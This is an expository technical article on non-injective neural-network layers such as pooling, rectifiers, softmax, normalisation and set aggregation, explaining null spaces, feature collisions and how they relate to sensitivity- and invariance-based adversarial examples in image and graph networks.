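# Many-to-one layers in neural networks and their relation to adversarial perturbations

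## Pooling, lost information and two kinds of adversarial example

A neural network is a function built from many simpler functions, called layers, that run one after another. An image classifier, the main example here, takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel in colour), and returns a label such as "dog" or "7". Some of its layers give the same output for different inputs. For instance, a layer that keeps only the largest number in each small patch of the picture gives the same output when the other numbers change, as long as they stay smaller. Changing only those smaller numbers in this way therefore changes the picture without changing the network's answer.

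Research on the reliability of networks has mostly dealt with the opposite problem, changes that a person would hardly notice but that alter the network's answer. To judge whether networks make these errors because their layers discard information, one has to distinguish reacting to changes that should not matter from ignoring changes that should.

### Layers, pooling and aggregation

Write x for the input and f₁, f₂, …, f_L for the layers. The first layer computes f₁(x), the second applies f₂ to the result, and so on, so that the whole network is

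F(x) = f_L( … f₂(f₁(x)) … ).

A layer's outputs are called its activations, and together they form the network's internal representation of the input at that depth. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) build a typical layer from a matrix of learned weights, a list of learned constants and a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Image networks rely heavily on convolutional layers, whose matrix applies one small set of weights at every position in the picture. The final scores, one per class, are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

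A pooling layer has no learned weights. It slides a window over a grid of activations and replaces the entries in each window with their maximum (max pooling) or their mean (average pooling). *Pooling*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example in which a 2 × 2 window moves one step at a time across a 3 × 3 grid with the rows 0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8. Max pooling gives 4, 5, 7 and 8, and average pooling gives 2, 3, 5 and 6. Five of the nine entries (0, 1, 2, 3 and 6) are not the largest in any window, so small changes to them don't affect the max-pooled output.

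Designers accept this loss for two reasons. A 2 × 2 window that moves two steps at a time halves the grid's height and width, so later layers have a quarter as many numbers to process. Pooling also absorbs some small shifts, so a slight movement of the camera need not change the prediction. In an example from the same textbook chapter, a 4 × 4 grid holds a single 1 among zeros. Moving the 1 from the first column to the second leaves the pooled output unchanged, because both positions lie in the same block. Moving it to the third column changes the output, because it crosses into another block. Pooling over small windows is therefore invariant to only some shifts. Global pooling, which takes the maximum or the mean over the entire grid, comes much closer to full invariance because it discards position. Many current image networks instead shrink the grid in intermediate layers with convolutions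 that move in steps of two, and keep only a global average just before the final classifier. This does not by itself avoid the loss, because any linear map with fewer outputs than inputs sends some different inputs to the same output.

Other networks combine the elements of a collection in a similar way, an operation usually called aggregation. The aim is to ignore the order of the elements, which has no meaning in a laser scanner's point cloud or a list of the galaxies in a cluster. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) describes a design for functions that are "indifferent" to order. It transforms every element with the same function, adds up the results and processes the sum further. The order of the elements doesn't affect the sum, but a plain sum can also lose differences that a designer may want to keep. For example, 1, 2 and 5 add up to 8, and so do 2, 3 and 3. How much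 an aggregation step loses beyond order depends on the transformation before the sum. Pooling also ignores order, but on a smaller scale. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Pooling*, point out that rearranging the entries inside a pooling cell doesn't affect the output.

### Collisions, preimages and null spaces

A map is injective if it sends different inputs to different outputs. The map from x to 2x + 1 is injective, so an output of 7 can only come from an input of 3. Taking the mean of two numbers is not injective, because (5, 3) and (4, 4) both give 4. A layer that is not injective is called many-to-one.

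The pair (5, 3) and (4, 4) is a collision, which means two different inputs that produce the same activations at some layer. Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, took the word from hashing, which turns data into short codes and sometimes gives two items the same code. A collision is exact if the activations are equal and approximate if they are nearly equal. The inputs (5, 3) and (4, 4.002), with means of 4 and 4.001, collide only approximately.

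The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. A map is injective exactly when no preimage contains more than one input. For the mean of two numbers, the preimage of 4 contains every pair that adds up to 8, including (100, −92). These pairs form an infinite straight line. For the maximum of two numbers, the preimage of 4 contains every pair in which one number equals 4 and the other is no larger. These pairs form two half-lines that meet in a corner at (4, 4).

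For a linear map given by a matrix A, one object describes all the preimages at once. The null space of A is the set of vectors v with Av = 0, and its dimension is the nullity. Adding such a vector to any input has no effect on the output, because

A(x + v) = Ax + Av = Ax.

The mean of two numbers corresponds to the matrix A = [½ ½]. Its null space consists of the vectors (t, −t) for every number t, so the nullity is 1. Adding (10, −10) to (5, 3) gives (15, −7), and the mean is still 4. Adding any multiple of (10, −10) to any pair also leaves that pair's mean unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, use the term "harmless perturbations" for changes that leave a network's output completely unchanged, and stress that their size is irrelevant.

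The maximum is not linear and has no null space in this sense. The changes that leave its output unchanged depend on the input. At (4, 1), the second number can rise by 3 before the output changes, while at (4, 3.9) it can rise by only 0.1.

### Why collisions persist

If two inputs x and x′ have the same activations at layer i, and each later layer takes only the previous layer's activations as input, then every later layer produces the same output for both, including the logits and the prediction. In the small example above, (5, 3) and (4, 4) both become 4 after averaging; if the next layer multiplies by 3 and subtracts 2, both become 10. Training the later layers better would not help, because the difference between the two inputs has already been lost. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) note in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* that a non-injective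 function followed by an injective one is still non-injective.

If two inputs produce the same activations at one layer in a chain, they produce the same activations at every later layer. The preimage of x's activations, meaning the set of inputs that produce them, therefore stays the same or grows with depth. All inputs that share x's activations at some hidden layer also share its logits, and all inputs that share its logits also share its predicted label. The set of inputs that share a label is enormous. A digit classifier, for example, divides every possible image among only ten labels, so it must be many-to-one at its output. A classifier that gave every image its own label would be useless, so being many-to-one is a flaw only when the network merges inputs it should distinguish.

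The argument holds only if the later layers receive their input solely from the layer where the collision occurs. Many modern networks contain skip connections, which carry activations around a layer and either add them to its output or set them alongside it. If a later layer receives both the mean of (5, 3) and the original pair, the collision at the averaging step has no consequence. If a collision is only approximate, later layers can also amplify the remaining difference. Multiplying by 1,000, for example, turns a gap of 0.001 into a gap of 1, so one has to check at the output whether two nearly equal representations still lead to the same decision.

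### What counts as an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought the opposite failure to wide attention in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a classifier mislabel an image, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that was very hard to see. They called the altered images "adversarial examples" and reported that many also misled networks trained with other settings or on other data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates similar attacks on the simpler classifiers in spam filters to 2004, and says defence still needs more research.

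Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on how it is measured. Let δ = x′ − x be the list of pixel changes. The Euclidean norm of δ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute change. Consider a greyscale image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a maximum norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 under both norms, so it is the larger of the two changes under the maximum norm but the smaller under the Euclidean norm.

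Neither number measures what people see, as Carlini and Wagner admit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* with a photograph of a goldfinch. A change with a Euclidean norm of 19 can replace the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm leaves it recognisable as a goldfinch. The size of a change therefore does not determine whether the correct label has changed. That depends on an oracle, meaning whatever fixes the true label of an input, which in practice is usually a group of people. Tramèr and colleagues counted an image's label as changed if more than 70 per cent of their human judges agreed on the same new one.

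*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses an oracle, which gives the true label o(x) of an input x, to distinguish two ways a deliberately altered input can make a classifier fail. The classifier's predicted label is D(x).

- In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the true label is the same and the prediction differs: o(x′) = o(x), but D(x′) ≠ D(x). The classifier has reacted to something irrelevant.
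- In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label differs and the network's response is the same: o(x′) ≠ o(x), but G(x′) = G(x). Here G can stand for the activations at a chosen layer, for the logits or just for the predicted label. The classifier has failed to react to something relevant.

Jacobsen and colleagues use the term "perturbation-based" for what Tramèr and colleagues call "sensitivity-based" examples. The second term is clearer because both kinds of adversarial example involve a perturbation. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' invariance-based examples, changing only 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but the classifiers still predict 3.

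The choice of G affects how hard invariance-based examples are to find. If G is only the predicted label and the change can be of any size, they are trivial to find. Given an image of an 8, any image of another digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 qualifies. Tramèr and colleagues, who work with predicted labels, avoid this by limiting the norm of the change. They also require the oracle to give the new image a proper label, which excludes images scrambled beyond recognition. Jacobsen and colleagues do not limit the size of the change, but where they require equal activations or equal logits, the condition is much stricter and an ordinary misclassification does not meet it.

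For an input that the network classified correctly to begin with, there are four possible outcomes of a change:

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True label stays the same** | Intended tolerance | Sensitivity-based adversarial example |
| **True label changes** | Invariance-based adversarial example | Intended response, if the new prediction is correct |

A representation-preserving change is an input change that leaves the activations at a named layer, and so at every layer computed only from it, exactly as they were. The prediction cannot change, so every such change belongs in the left-hand column, whether it is invisible or covers the whole picture. It is never an adversarial example in the usual, sensitivity-based sense, and it makes a correct classifier wrong only if it also changes the correct answer. The word "harmless" in Chen and colleagues'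 term therefore means that the output stays the same, not that it is still right. They propose using very large perturbations of this kind to hide the content of images from human viewers while a network still classifies them as before.

Lost information does not directly explain why networks are vulnerable to small perturbations. A many-to-one layer can explain why a network fails to respond to a change in its input, whereas a sensitivity-based adversarial example is a change that the network responds to when it should not. In a plain chain of layers, the prediction can change only if some part of the perturbation survives every layer, including pooling. If lost information does contribute to this vulnerability, it must do so indirectly, for instance by leaving the network to rely on whatever information remains.

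## Theory: the changes that each kind of layer cannot register

Let z be the list of numbers that enters a layer f, and let δ be a change to that list. The layer does not register the change if f(z + δ) = f(z). Chen and colleagues gather all changes of this kind into one set,

H(z) = {δ : f(z + δ) = f(z)},

and derive its contents for the common types of layer. The set is the preimage of f(z), shifted so that z itself sits at zero, and it always contains δ = 0. For the first layer, z is the picture. For a deeper layer, z is a list of activations that nobody can edit directly, so a change that belongs to H(z) there may not correspond to any change in the picture.

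An injective layer has H(z) = {0} at every input. Chen and colleagues prove this in a lemma, where they also state that every other layer has H(z) ≠ {0}. That is true at some inputs, but not always at all of them. For example, a rectifier is many-to-one, but it registers every change when every component of its input is positive.

### Linear layers

A linear layer with weights A and constants b computes f(z) = Az + b. The constants cancel in the difference between two outputs, so H(z) is the null space of A at every input.

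Suppose the layer has n inputs. A change δ goes unregistered when, for each output, a weighted sum of the entries of δ equals zero. Each of these conditions removes one of the n dimensions, unless the conditions before it already imply it. The number of independent conditions is the rank r of A, so the null space has dimension n − r. Chen and colleagues state this as their first theorem and prove it by citing the rank-nullity theorem of linear algebra.

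For example, a layer with inputs z₁, z₂ and z₃ and outputs z₁ + z₂ and z₂ + z₃ has n = 3 and r = 2. The changes it cannot register are the multiples of (1, −1, 1). Adding a third output, z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃, would give the layer as many outputs as inputs, but this output is the sum of the other two, so the rank would stay at 2 and the layer still would not register those changes.

The rank of the weight matrix cannot exceed the number of outputs, m. A linear layer with n inputs and fewer outputs therefore has at least n − m independent input directions that do not affect its output, regardless of training. Chen and colleagues expect exactly n − m in practice, because training from a random start usually leaves the rows of the matrix independent. If the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, the null space may consist of just the zero vector, but this is not guaranteed. The theorem also applies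 to convolutional layers, which are linear and can be written as a single large matrix.

Some layers compute their weights from the input, for instance when a network merges similar parts of a picture and weights each part by its size. *Task-Relevant Null-Space Residuals for Non-Injective Neural Mappings* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the null-space description to such a layer only for the weights that the current input produces. A change to the input that lies in this null space can still alter the output if it also alters the weights.

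### One window under average and max pooling

Average pooling is a linear layer with fixed weights. The mean of a window stays the same exactly when the changes to its entries sum to zero. This is one linear constraint, so three of the four independent directions of change in a 2 × 2 window leave the mean unchanged. If windows overlap, the changes must sum to zero in all of them at once. For example, in a 3 × 3 grid with the rows 0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8, adding and subtracting 1 in a checkerboard pattern, starting with +1 in the top left corner, gives the rows 1 0 3, 2 5 4 and 7 6 9. The averages of the four overlapping 2 × 2 windows are still 2, 3, 5 and 6.

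Max pooling needs a different argument. Let c be the largest entry in the window. The output stays at c if two conditions hold:

- No entry ends up above c, so δᵢ ≤ c − zᵢ for every entry i.
- At least one entry ends up exactly at c.

In the simplest case, the largest entry stays the same and every other entry can take any value up to c. The conditions also allow the largest entry to fall if another rises to c.

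A window with 6 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 5 in the bottom row has a mean of 4 and a maximum of 6. The table lists four changes to this window, with the entries in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right.

| Change | New window | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 2, 3, 5 | 4 | 6 |
| −1, +3, −2, 0 | 5, 5, 1, 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0, +4, −53, +1 | 6, 6, −50, 6 | −8 | 6 |
| −2, 0, 0, +1 | 4, 2, 3, 6 | 3.75 | 6 |
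| 0, +2, −3, +1 | 6, 4, 0, 6 | 4 | 6 |

Average pooling does not register the change (−1, +3, −2, 0), because its entries sum to zero. Max pooling registers it, because the largest entry falls to 5 and nothing else reaches 6. Max pooling does not register (0, +4, −53, +1), which leaves the maximum at 6, but average pooling does, because the mean falls by 12. If the bottom-right entry were 5.5 instead of 5, the same change would raise the maximum to 6.5. Neither kind of pooling registers the change in the last row.

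Max pooling does not register the change (−2, 0, 0, +1), but it does register half of it. The halved change, (−1, 0, 0, +0.5), produces the window 5, 2, 3, 5.5 and lowers the output to 5.5. Shrinking an unregistered change can therefore make the layer register it. This happens only when the full change moves the maximum from one entry to another, which in this window requires some entry to rise by at least 1, the gap between 6 and 5. If every entry moves by less than 0.5, the top left entry remains the largest and the output is its new value. For changes that small, max pooling behaves like a linear layer that copies one entry and drops three, so it loses as many directions as average pooling does.

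### Rectifiers and their smooth relatives

A rectifier acts on each entry separately, so a change δ to its input z leaves the output the same exactly when δᵢ = 0 wherever zᵢ is positive and zᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 0 everywhere else. For example, z = (2, −1, −0.5) gives the output (2, 0, 0). The first entry must stay the same, while the second can rise by at most 1 and the third by at most 0.5, and both can fall by any amount. The set of such changes has as many dimensions as z has entries at or below zero.

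Whether a rectifier loses information therefore depends on its input. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) points out that a rectifier is one-to-one on the positive numbers. A second rectifier placed directly after the first loses nothing further, because it leaves its input unchanged.

In most networks a linear layer precedes the ReLU, so together they compute max(0, Wx + b) entry by entry. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) describes the preimage of a given output. Each positive entry of the output gives an equation that confines x to a flat surface, while each zero entry gives an inequality that confines x to one side of such a surface. The preimage is the set of all x that satisfy these conditions, and it can be empty, a single point or a region.

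Behrmann and colleagues examined this in a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. They gave its first rectifier layer 3,500 outputs, more than four times the number of pixels, so that roughly 784 would be positive for a typical image. With 784 or more positive outputs, they took the preimage to be a single image. Between 723 and 784, some test images had bounded preimages and others had unbounded ones. With fewer than 723, the preimages were unbounded. Bounded preimages contained more than one image only when the equations determined the image so closely that any remaining change was imperceptible. A layer much wider than its input can therefore lose information about some images but not others.

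Many recent networks replace the rectifier with a smoother function such as GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For large positive z the output is close to z, as with a rectifier. As z decreases from zero, the output falls to a minimum of about −0.17 at z ≈ −0.75 and then rises back towards zero. Every negative output above the minimum therefore comes from exactly two inputs, as *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025) notes for GELU and for the similar function SiLU. For example, −0.5 and roughly −1.05 both give −0.154.

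This exact loss is much smaller than a rectifier's, because a negative entry has only one other value that gives the same output, at a fixed distance, rather than a half-line of them. *Tempo* (2022), a method for saving memory during training, uses this property to discard the input of GELU and recover it from the output, recording only which side of the minimum each number came from. Hard swish, which has the same general shape but takes less computation, combines the two patterns, since its output is zero at z = 0 and at every z ≤ −3.

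### Softmax and layer normalisation

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Adding the same constant c to every score multiplies each result and the total by eᶜ, which cancels, so the outputs stay the same. Chen and colleagues prove this and conclude that no other change to the scores leaves the outputs the same. They don't prove that second claim, but it follows from the ratio of two outputs. This ratio is e raised to the difference between their scores, so if the outputs stay the same, the differences between scores do too, and every score must have changed by the same amount.

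H(z) is therefore the same straight line through zero for every input, even though softmax is not linear. For example, the scores (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) both give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Losing this difference hardly matters for classification, since adding the same constant to every score does not change which score is highest.

Layer normalisation, which is used throughout language models and vision transformers, discards more. It subtracts the mean of a list from each entry, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, show that this amounts to removing the part of the list that lies along (1, 1, …, 1) and setting the length of the rest to a fixed value. Adding a constant to every entry therefore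 leaves the output unchanged, as does multiplying all the differences from the mean by the same positive factor. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (5, 7, 9) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22) before the learned scale and shift. In practice, the denominator includes a small constant to prevent division by zero, so multiplying the differences changes the output slightly, but adding a constant to every entry still has no effect.

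Gupta and colleagues also measured the size of the discarded part by passing a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models. The internal vectors had, on average, almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1), even in two Llama models whose normalisation step does not remove that component. This suggests that the subtraction discards little information in these models. The lengths of the vectors, by contrast, varied a great deal, and normalisation cut the spread by a factor of between 10 and 100. However, skip connections carry the original vectors around most of these steps, so the lengths remain available to the rest of the network.

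### Which losses depend on the input

The layers differ in three respects that affect what one can do with a collision.

| Layer | Changes it does not register | Same set for every input? | Unbounded? | Includes arbitrarily small changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with rank below n | The null space | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average pooling | Changes that sum to zero in every window | Yes | Yes | Yes |
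| Softmax | One constant added to all entries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max pooling | Changes that keep each window's maximum | No | Yes, downwards | Yes |
| Rectifier | Entries at or below zero move but stay there | No | Yes, downwards, if any entry is at or below zero | Only if any entry is at or below zero |
| GELU, SiLU | A negative entry moves to its one alternative | No | No | No |
| Layer normalisation | A common constant, or a stretch around the mean | No | Yes | Yes |

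If the set of unregistered changes is the same for every input, one can compute a change from the weights alone and add it to any picture without altering the layer's output. The sets for linear layers, average pooling and softmax are also closed under addition, so the sum of two unregistered changes is unregistered too. The set for max pooling need not be closed. In the window 6, 2, 3, 5, the top right entry can rise by 4 or by 1 without changing the maximum, but if it rises by 5, the sum of the two, it becomes the new maximum.

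"Unbounded" describes the layer as a mathematical function, but the values it receives in a network can be limited. For example, a pixel cannot be darker than black. A rectifier's output cannot be negative, so the −50 in the example could not occur in a max-pooling layer that follows a rectifier.

When arbitrarily small changes to z can leave a layer's output unchanged, the inputs with that output form a continuous set around z. With GELU, these inputs are separate points. A gradual search that keeps the output fixed can move along a continuous set but not between separate points.

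### Counting lost directions in two networks

ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier with 50 layers. Near its end, a global average pooling layer reduces each of 2,048 grids of activations to one number. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that uses the network, lists the sizes: 7 × 7 × 2,048 numbers enter the layer and 1 × 1 × 2,048 leave it. The input thus has 100,352 numbers. The 2,048 averages are independent because no two of them share an entry, so the rank is 2,048 and the null space has dimension

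100,352 − 2,048 = 98,304.

The pooling layer's output does not change along 48 of the 49 independent directions in each grid, or about 98 per cent of all directions at that point in the network. Because an average does not depend on order, shuffling the 49 positions of each grid separately would not change the 2,048 averages that the classifier receives, even though activations from the same part of the picture would end up in different places.

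The second network, DeiT-Tiny, loses directions at the opposite end, in its first layer. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers that the later layers process. In the original design, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced, one learned linear map does this for every patch. DeiT-Tiny, a small version of this design, uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, so the map takes in 768 numbers. It puts out 192, according to *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020). The map therefore cannot register changes in at least 768 − 192 = 576 independent directions per patch. Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Exact feature collisions in neural networks*, computed the nullity from the trained weights and found exactly 576, so all 192 outputs are independent.

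The patches do not overlap, so the count for a whole image follows by multiplication. DeiT-Tiny takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, which contain 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each pixel belongs to one patch only, and one can choose an unregistered change for each patch without regard to its neighbours. That gives

196 × 576 = 112,896

unregistered directions out of 150,528, or exactly three quarters. With overlapping patches, as in many convolutional layers, a change to one patch would also alter its neighbours, and simple multiplication would fail.

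Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* that a change in the null space of the patch map does not change the output of the entire transformer. Such a change can be made directly in the picture, because there is no earlier layer for it to pass through. Skip connections cannot carry the missing information forward, because they all start after the patch map. The position code that the network adds to each patch is the same for every picture, so it does not carry the information either.

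If the patches are small enough or the output list is long enough, the layer's shape no longer guarantees a loss. ViT-Base with 16 × 16 patches, for example, maps 768 numbers to 768, yet Ozbulak and colleagues report a nullity of 13 for it, and Liu and colleagues report 2. The two groups may have used different trained weights, or different thresholds for treating a very small number as zero. A computer rarely finds an exact zero in a trained matrix, so these nullities are better read as counts of directions that the layer registers extremely weakly. The 576 for DeiT-Tiny does not depend on a threshold, because 192 outputs cannot register more than 192 of the 768 input directions.

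A layer that drops three quarters of the directions in its input may still keep most of what distinguishes one photograph from another, because real pictures vary much more along some directions than along others. The number of dropped directions shows how much freedom someone has to change the layer's input without changing its output, but not whether ordinary inputs ever differ in those ways.

### Injective layers and saturation

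Several common layers are exactly one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. Chen and colleagues list the sigmoid, tanh, leaky ReLU and ELU functions, along with batch normalisation once training has finished. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor, such as 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. With that factor, it turns −5 into −0.05, and dividing by 0.01 recovers the −5.

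Batch normalisation resembles layer normalisation but takes its mean and standard deviation from the training data. After training, these are fixed numbers μ and s for each feature, and the layer maps each input value z to γ(z − μ)/s + β, with a learned scale γ and shift β. If γ is not zero, one can solve for z. If γ is zero, the output is β for every z. Layer normalisation computes a new mean and standard deviation from each list it receives and does not output them, so its input cannot be recovered from its output alone.

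An injective layer can still bring different inputs very close together. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises from 0 to 1 and flattens out at both ends, which is known as saturation. Moving z from −5 to 5 raises the output by about 0.99, while moving it the same distance from 10 to 20 raises the output by only about 0.00005. Ozbulak and colleagues credit Li and colleagues with the observation that saturation can produce approximate collisions, in which the outputs are nearly but not exactly equal. GELU causes little exact loss, but it saturates too. Its outputs for z = −5 and z = −10 are both within two millionths of zero, so on strongly negative inputs it discards nearly as much as a rectifier does.

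Linear layers without a null space have a similar weakness, because there is always a direction in which a change affects the output least. Chen and colleagues show that this direction is the eigenvector of AᵀA with the smallest eigenvalue λ, and that a change of length 1 along it moves the output by √λ. For example, if a layer copies its first input and multiplies its second by 0.001, a change of 1 in the second input moves the output by only 0.001. Unlike a null-space change, this change has an effect that grows with its size, so a change of 1,000 would move the output by 1.

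A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so later layers can magnify a small difference only if rounding does not erase it. In the common 32-bit format, the numbers just below 1 lie about 0.00000006 apart, so the sigmoid of 20 and the sigmoid of 30 both round to exactly 1 and no later layer can separate them. The format is much finer near zero, so the sigmoids of −20 and −30 remain distinct.

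## Theory: sums, means and maxima over sets, graphs and token sequences

The layers described so far take a list of fixed length in which each position has its own meaning, but much data does not come in that form. A laser scanner may return 900 points for one chair and 1,100 for another, and an atom in a molecule may have one neighbour or four. Aggregation turns any number of vectors into one vector of fixed length, usually by taking the sum, mean or maximum of each coordinate across the vectors.

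Aggregation ignores the order of elements but can depend on how often each one occurs, so its input is a multiset, an unordered collection in which an element can occur more than once. {1, 1, 2} and {2, 1, 1} are the same multiset, while {1, 2} is a different one. A collision requires two different multisets, and small examples are easy to find.

| Pair of multisets | Sums | Means | Maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
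| {1, 3} and {2, 2} | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| {1, 2} and {1, 1, 2, 2} | 3 and 6 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| {1, 3, 5} and {2, 2, 5} | 9 and 9 | 3 and 3 | 5 and 5 |

Of the sum, mean and maximum, only the maximum separates {1, 3} from {2, 2}, and only the sum separates {1, 2} from {1, 1, 2, 2}. All three are the same for {1, 3, 5} and {2, 2, 5}, so a network that computes all of them still has collisions.

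### When a sum can be injective

Transforming each element before adding can remove these collisions. If each number x is first mapped to (x, x²), then {1, 3} gives (1, 1) + (3, 9) = (4, 10), while {2, 2} gives (2, 4) + (2, 4) = (4, 8). The sum and the sum of squares together identify any two numbers. Squaring the sum, subtracting the sum of squares and halving the result gives the product of the two numbers, here (16 − 10)/2 = 3. Only 1 and 3 have the sum 4 and the product 3.

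Distinguishing any two collections of three numbers takes three totals, the sums of x, x² and x³. The first two totals are 12 and 62 for both {1, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 7}, but the third is 342 for one and 378 for the other. In the same way, n numbers need n powers. If the size of the collection can vary, the encoding also needs a constant entry that counts the elements. Otherwise {2} and {2, 0} would have the same encoding, because a zero adds nothing to any of the totals.

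*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) points out that no encoding can do the same for the mean or the maximum. For any encoding f, {x} and {x, x} both have the mean f(x) and the maximum f(x). If all collections have the same size, the mean is the sum divided by a constant, so it loses no more information than the sum. The maximum still loses more, since {x, x, y} and {x, y, y} have the same maximum.

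Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* that a suitable encoding makes the sum injective if the collections have a bounded size and the possible elements are countable, meaning that they can be numbered first, second, third and so on. Atom types, words and whole numbers are countable, but the real numbers are not.

The proof works like decimal notation. Suppose every collection has fewer than ten items, and carbon counts as 0.1, hydrogen as 0.01 and oxygen as 0.001. The atoms of ethanol (two carbon, six hydrogen, one oxygen) then add up to 0.261, and each digit is the number of atoms of one type. If collections could be larger, ten hydrogen atoms would add up to 0.1, the same as one carbon atom.

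If there are finitely many element types, each can have its own coordinate, so the sum lists the count of each type. *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs* (2026) extends this to any set of mutually orthogonal feature vectors, for which a plain sum is injective without any learned encoding.

### Graph networks

Xu and colleagues wanted this result for graph neural networks, which process nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. Each layer aggregates the vectors of a node's neighbours and combines the result with the node's own vector. A final aggregation over all nodes produces one vector for the whole graph.

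Researchers compare these networks with the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, an older procedure for checking whether two graphs have the same structure. The test gives every node a label, then repeatedly replaces it with a new label that encodes the old one and the multiset of the neighbours' labels. If the two graphs end up with different collections of labels, their structures differ. Xu and colleagues proved that these networks cannot distinguish two graphs unless the test does, and that a network can match the test if all its aggregation and combination steps are injective.

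Even then, the network as a whole is not injective on graphs. It cannot distinguish a ring of six identical nodes from two separate rings of three, because in both cases every node has two neighbours identical to itself.

The choice of aggregation mattered in their experiments on REDDIT-BINARY, a set of 2,000 online discussion threads in which each node is a user and an edge joins two users if one replied to the other. The task was to tell which of two kinds of community a thread came from. All nodes started with the same vector. Networks that summed reached 92.4 per cent accuracy, while networks that averaged reached 50.0 per cent, no better than guessing. The mean of identical vectors is that same vector, so in the networks that averaged, all nodes in all threads shared one representation at each layer.

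Averaging reached 71.2 per cent once each node's starting vector included its number of neighbours. On chemical datasets, where atoms start with different labels, the gap between sum and mean was mostly smaller. The sum led by 82.7 to 80.9 per cent on NCI1, and the mean was slightly ahead on PTC. The mean's collisions reduce accuracy when the correct label depends on information the mean discards, and otherwise they may have very little effect.

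Putting a learned layer before the sum does not always prevent collisions either. If the layer is a linear map without added constants, followed by a rectifier, {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} and {2, 3} collide for every choice of weights. Each output unit multiplies every number by the same weight w and sets negative results to zero, so after summing, both multisets give 5w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) searches directly for collisions in trained graph networks.

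### Continuous features and near-collisions

The decimal encoding requires numbering the possible elements, which is impossible for coordinates, temperatures and activations because they can take any real value. Even where it applies, the encoding suits neural networks badly. It gives very different collections similar values, such as 0.10 for one carbon atom and 0.09 for nine hydrogen atoms. Reading off the digits also requires a function with sudden jumps, whereas networks compute continuous functions. If the functions before and after the sum must be continuous, the sum needs at least M entries to represent every continuous function of up to M real numbers, according to *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022). For graphs, the corresponding count in *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) is as many separate aggregations as the node has neighbours.

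Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs*, worked out which ordinary layers make the sum injective. They considered multisets of up to n vectors with d coordinates each. The layer before the sum applies a linear map with added constants and then an activation function, such as a rectifier or a sigmoid. The answer depends on that function:

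- If it is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and not a polynomial, 2nd + 1 outputs are enough for almost every choice of weights. The sigmoid, tanh and SiLU qualify. For 1,000 points in three-dimensional space this gives 6,001 outputs, about twice the number of coordinates.
- If it is piecewise linear, like the rectifier, no number of outputs is enough. The layer is then exactly linear in some small region, where {x, x} and {x − ε, x + ε} have the same sum for the same reason as {2, 2} and {1, 3}.

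An injective sum can still map different inputs to nearly identical outputs. If we encode each number x as (x, x²) and add the encodings, {2, 2} gives (4, 8) and {1.99, 2.01} gives (4, 8.0002). Each number has moved by 0.01, but the output has moved by only 0.0002. Moving each number by 0.001 instead changes the output by 0.000002, so a change ten times smaller has a hundredth of the effect.

A map is bi-Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs lies between two fixed positive multiples of the distance between the inputs. Amir and colleagues proved that no sum of separately encoded elements has this property if the encoding is differentiable at even one point. Near that point the encoding is almost linear, so small, equal and opposite movements of two elements almost cancel in the sum.

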